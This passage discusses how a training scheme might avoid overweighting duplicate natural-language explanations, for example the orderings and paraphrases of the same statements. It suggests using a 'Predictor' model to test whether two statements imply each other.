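Duplicate explanations are harder to correct for when they are written in natural language. Three statements can appear in six orders, so training that scored each order as a separate explanation would give the set six times its proper weight. A program could avoid this by ignoring the order, but no formula counts the paraphrases of a sentence. The system could use the Predictor to estimate the probability that each of two statements implies the other, and merge them if both probabilities are close to 1. This would catch only the paraphrases that the Predictor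 can identify, which are the ones least likely to distort its estimates.
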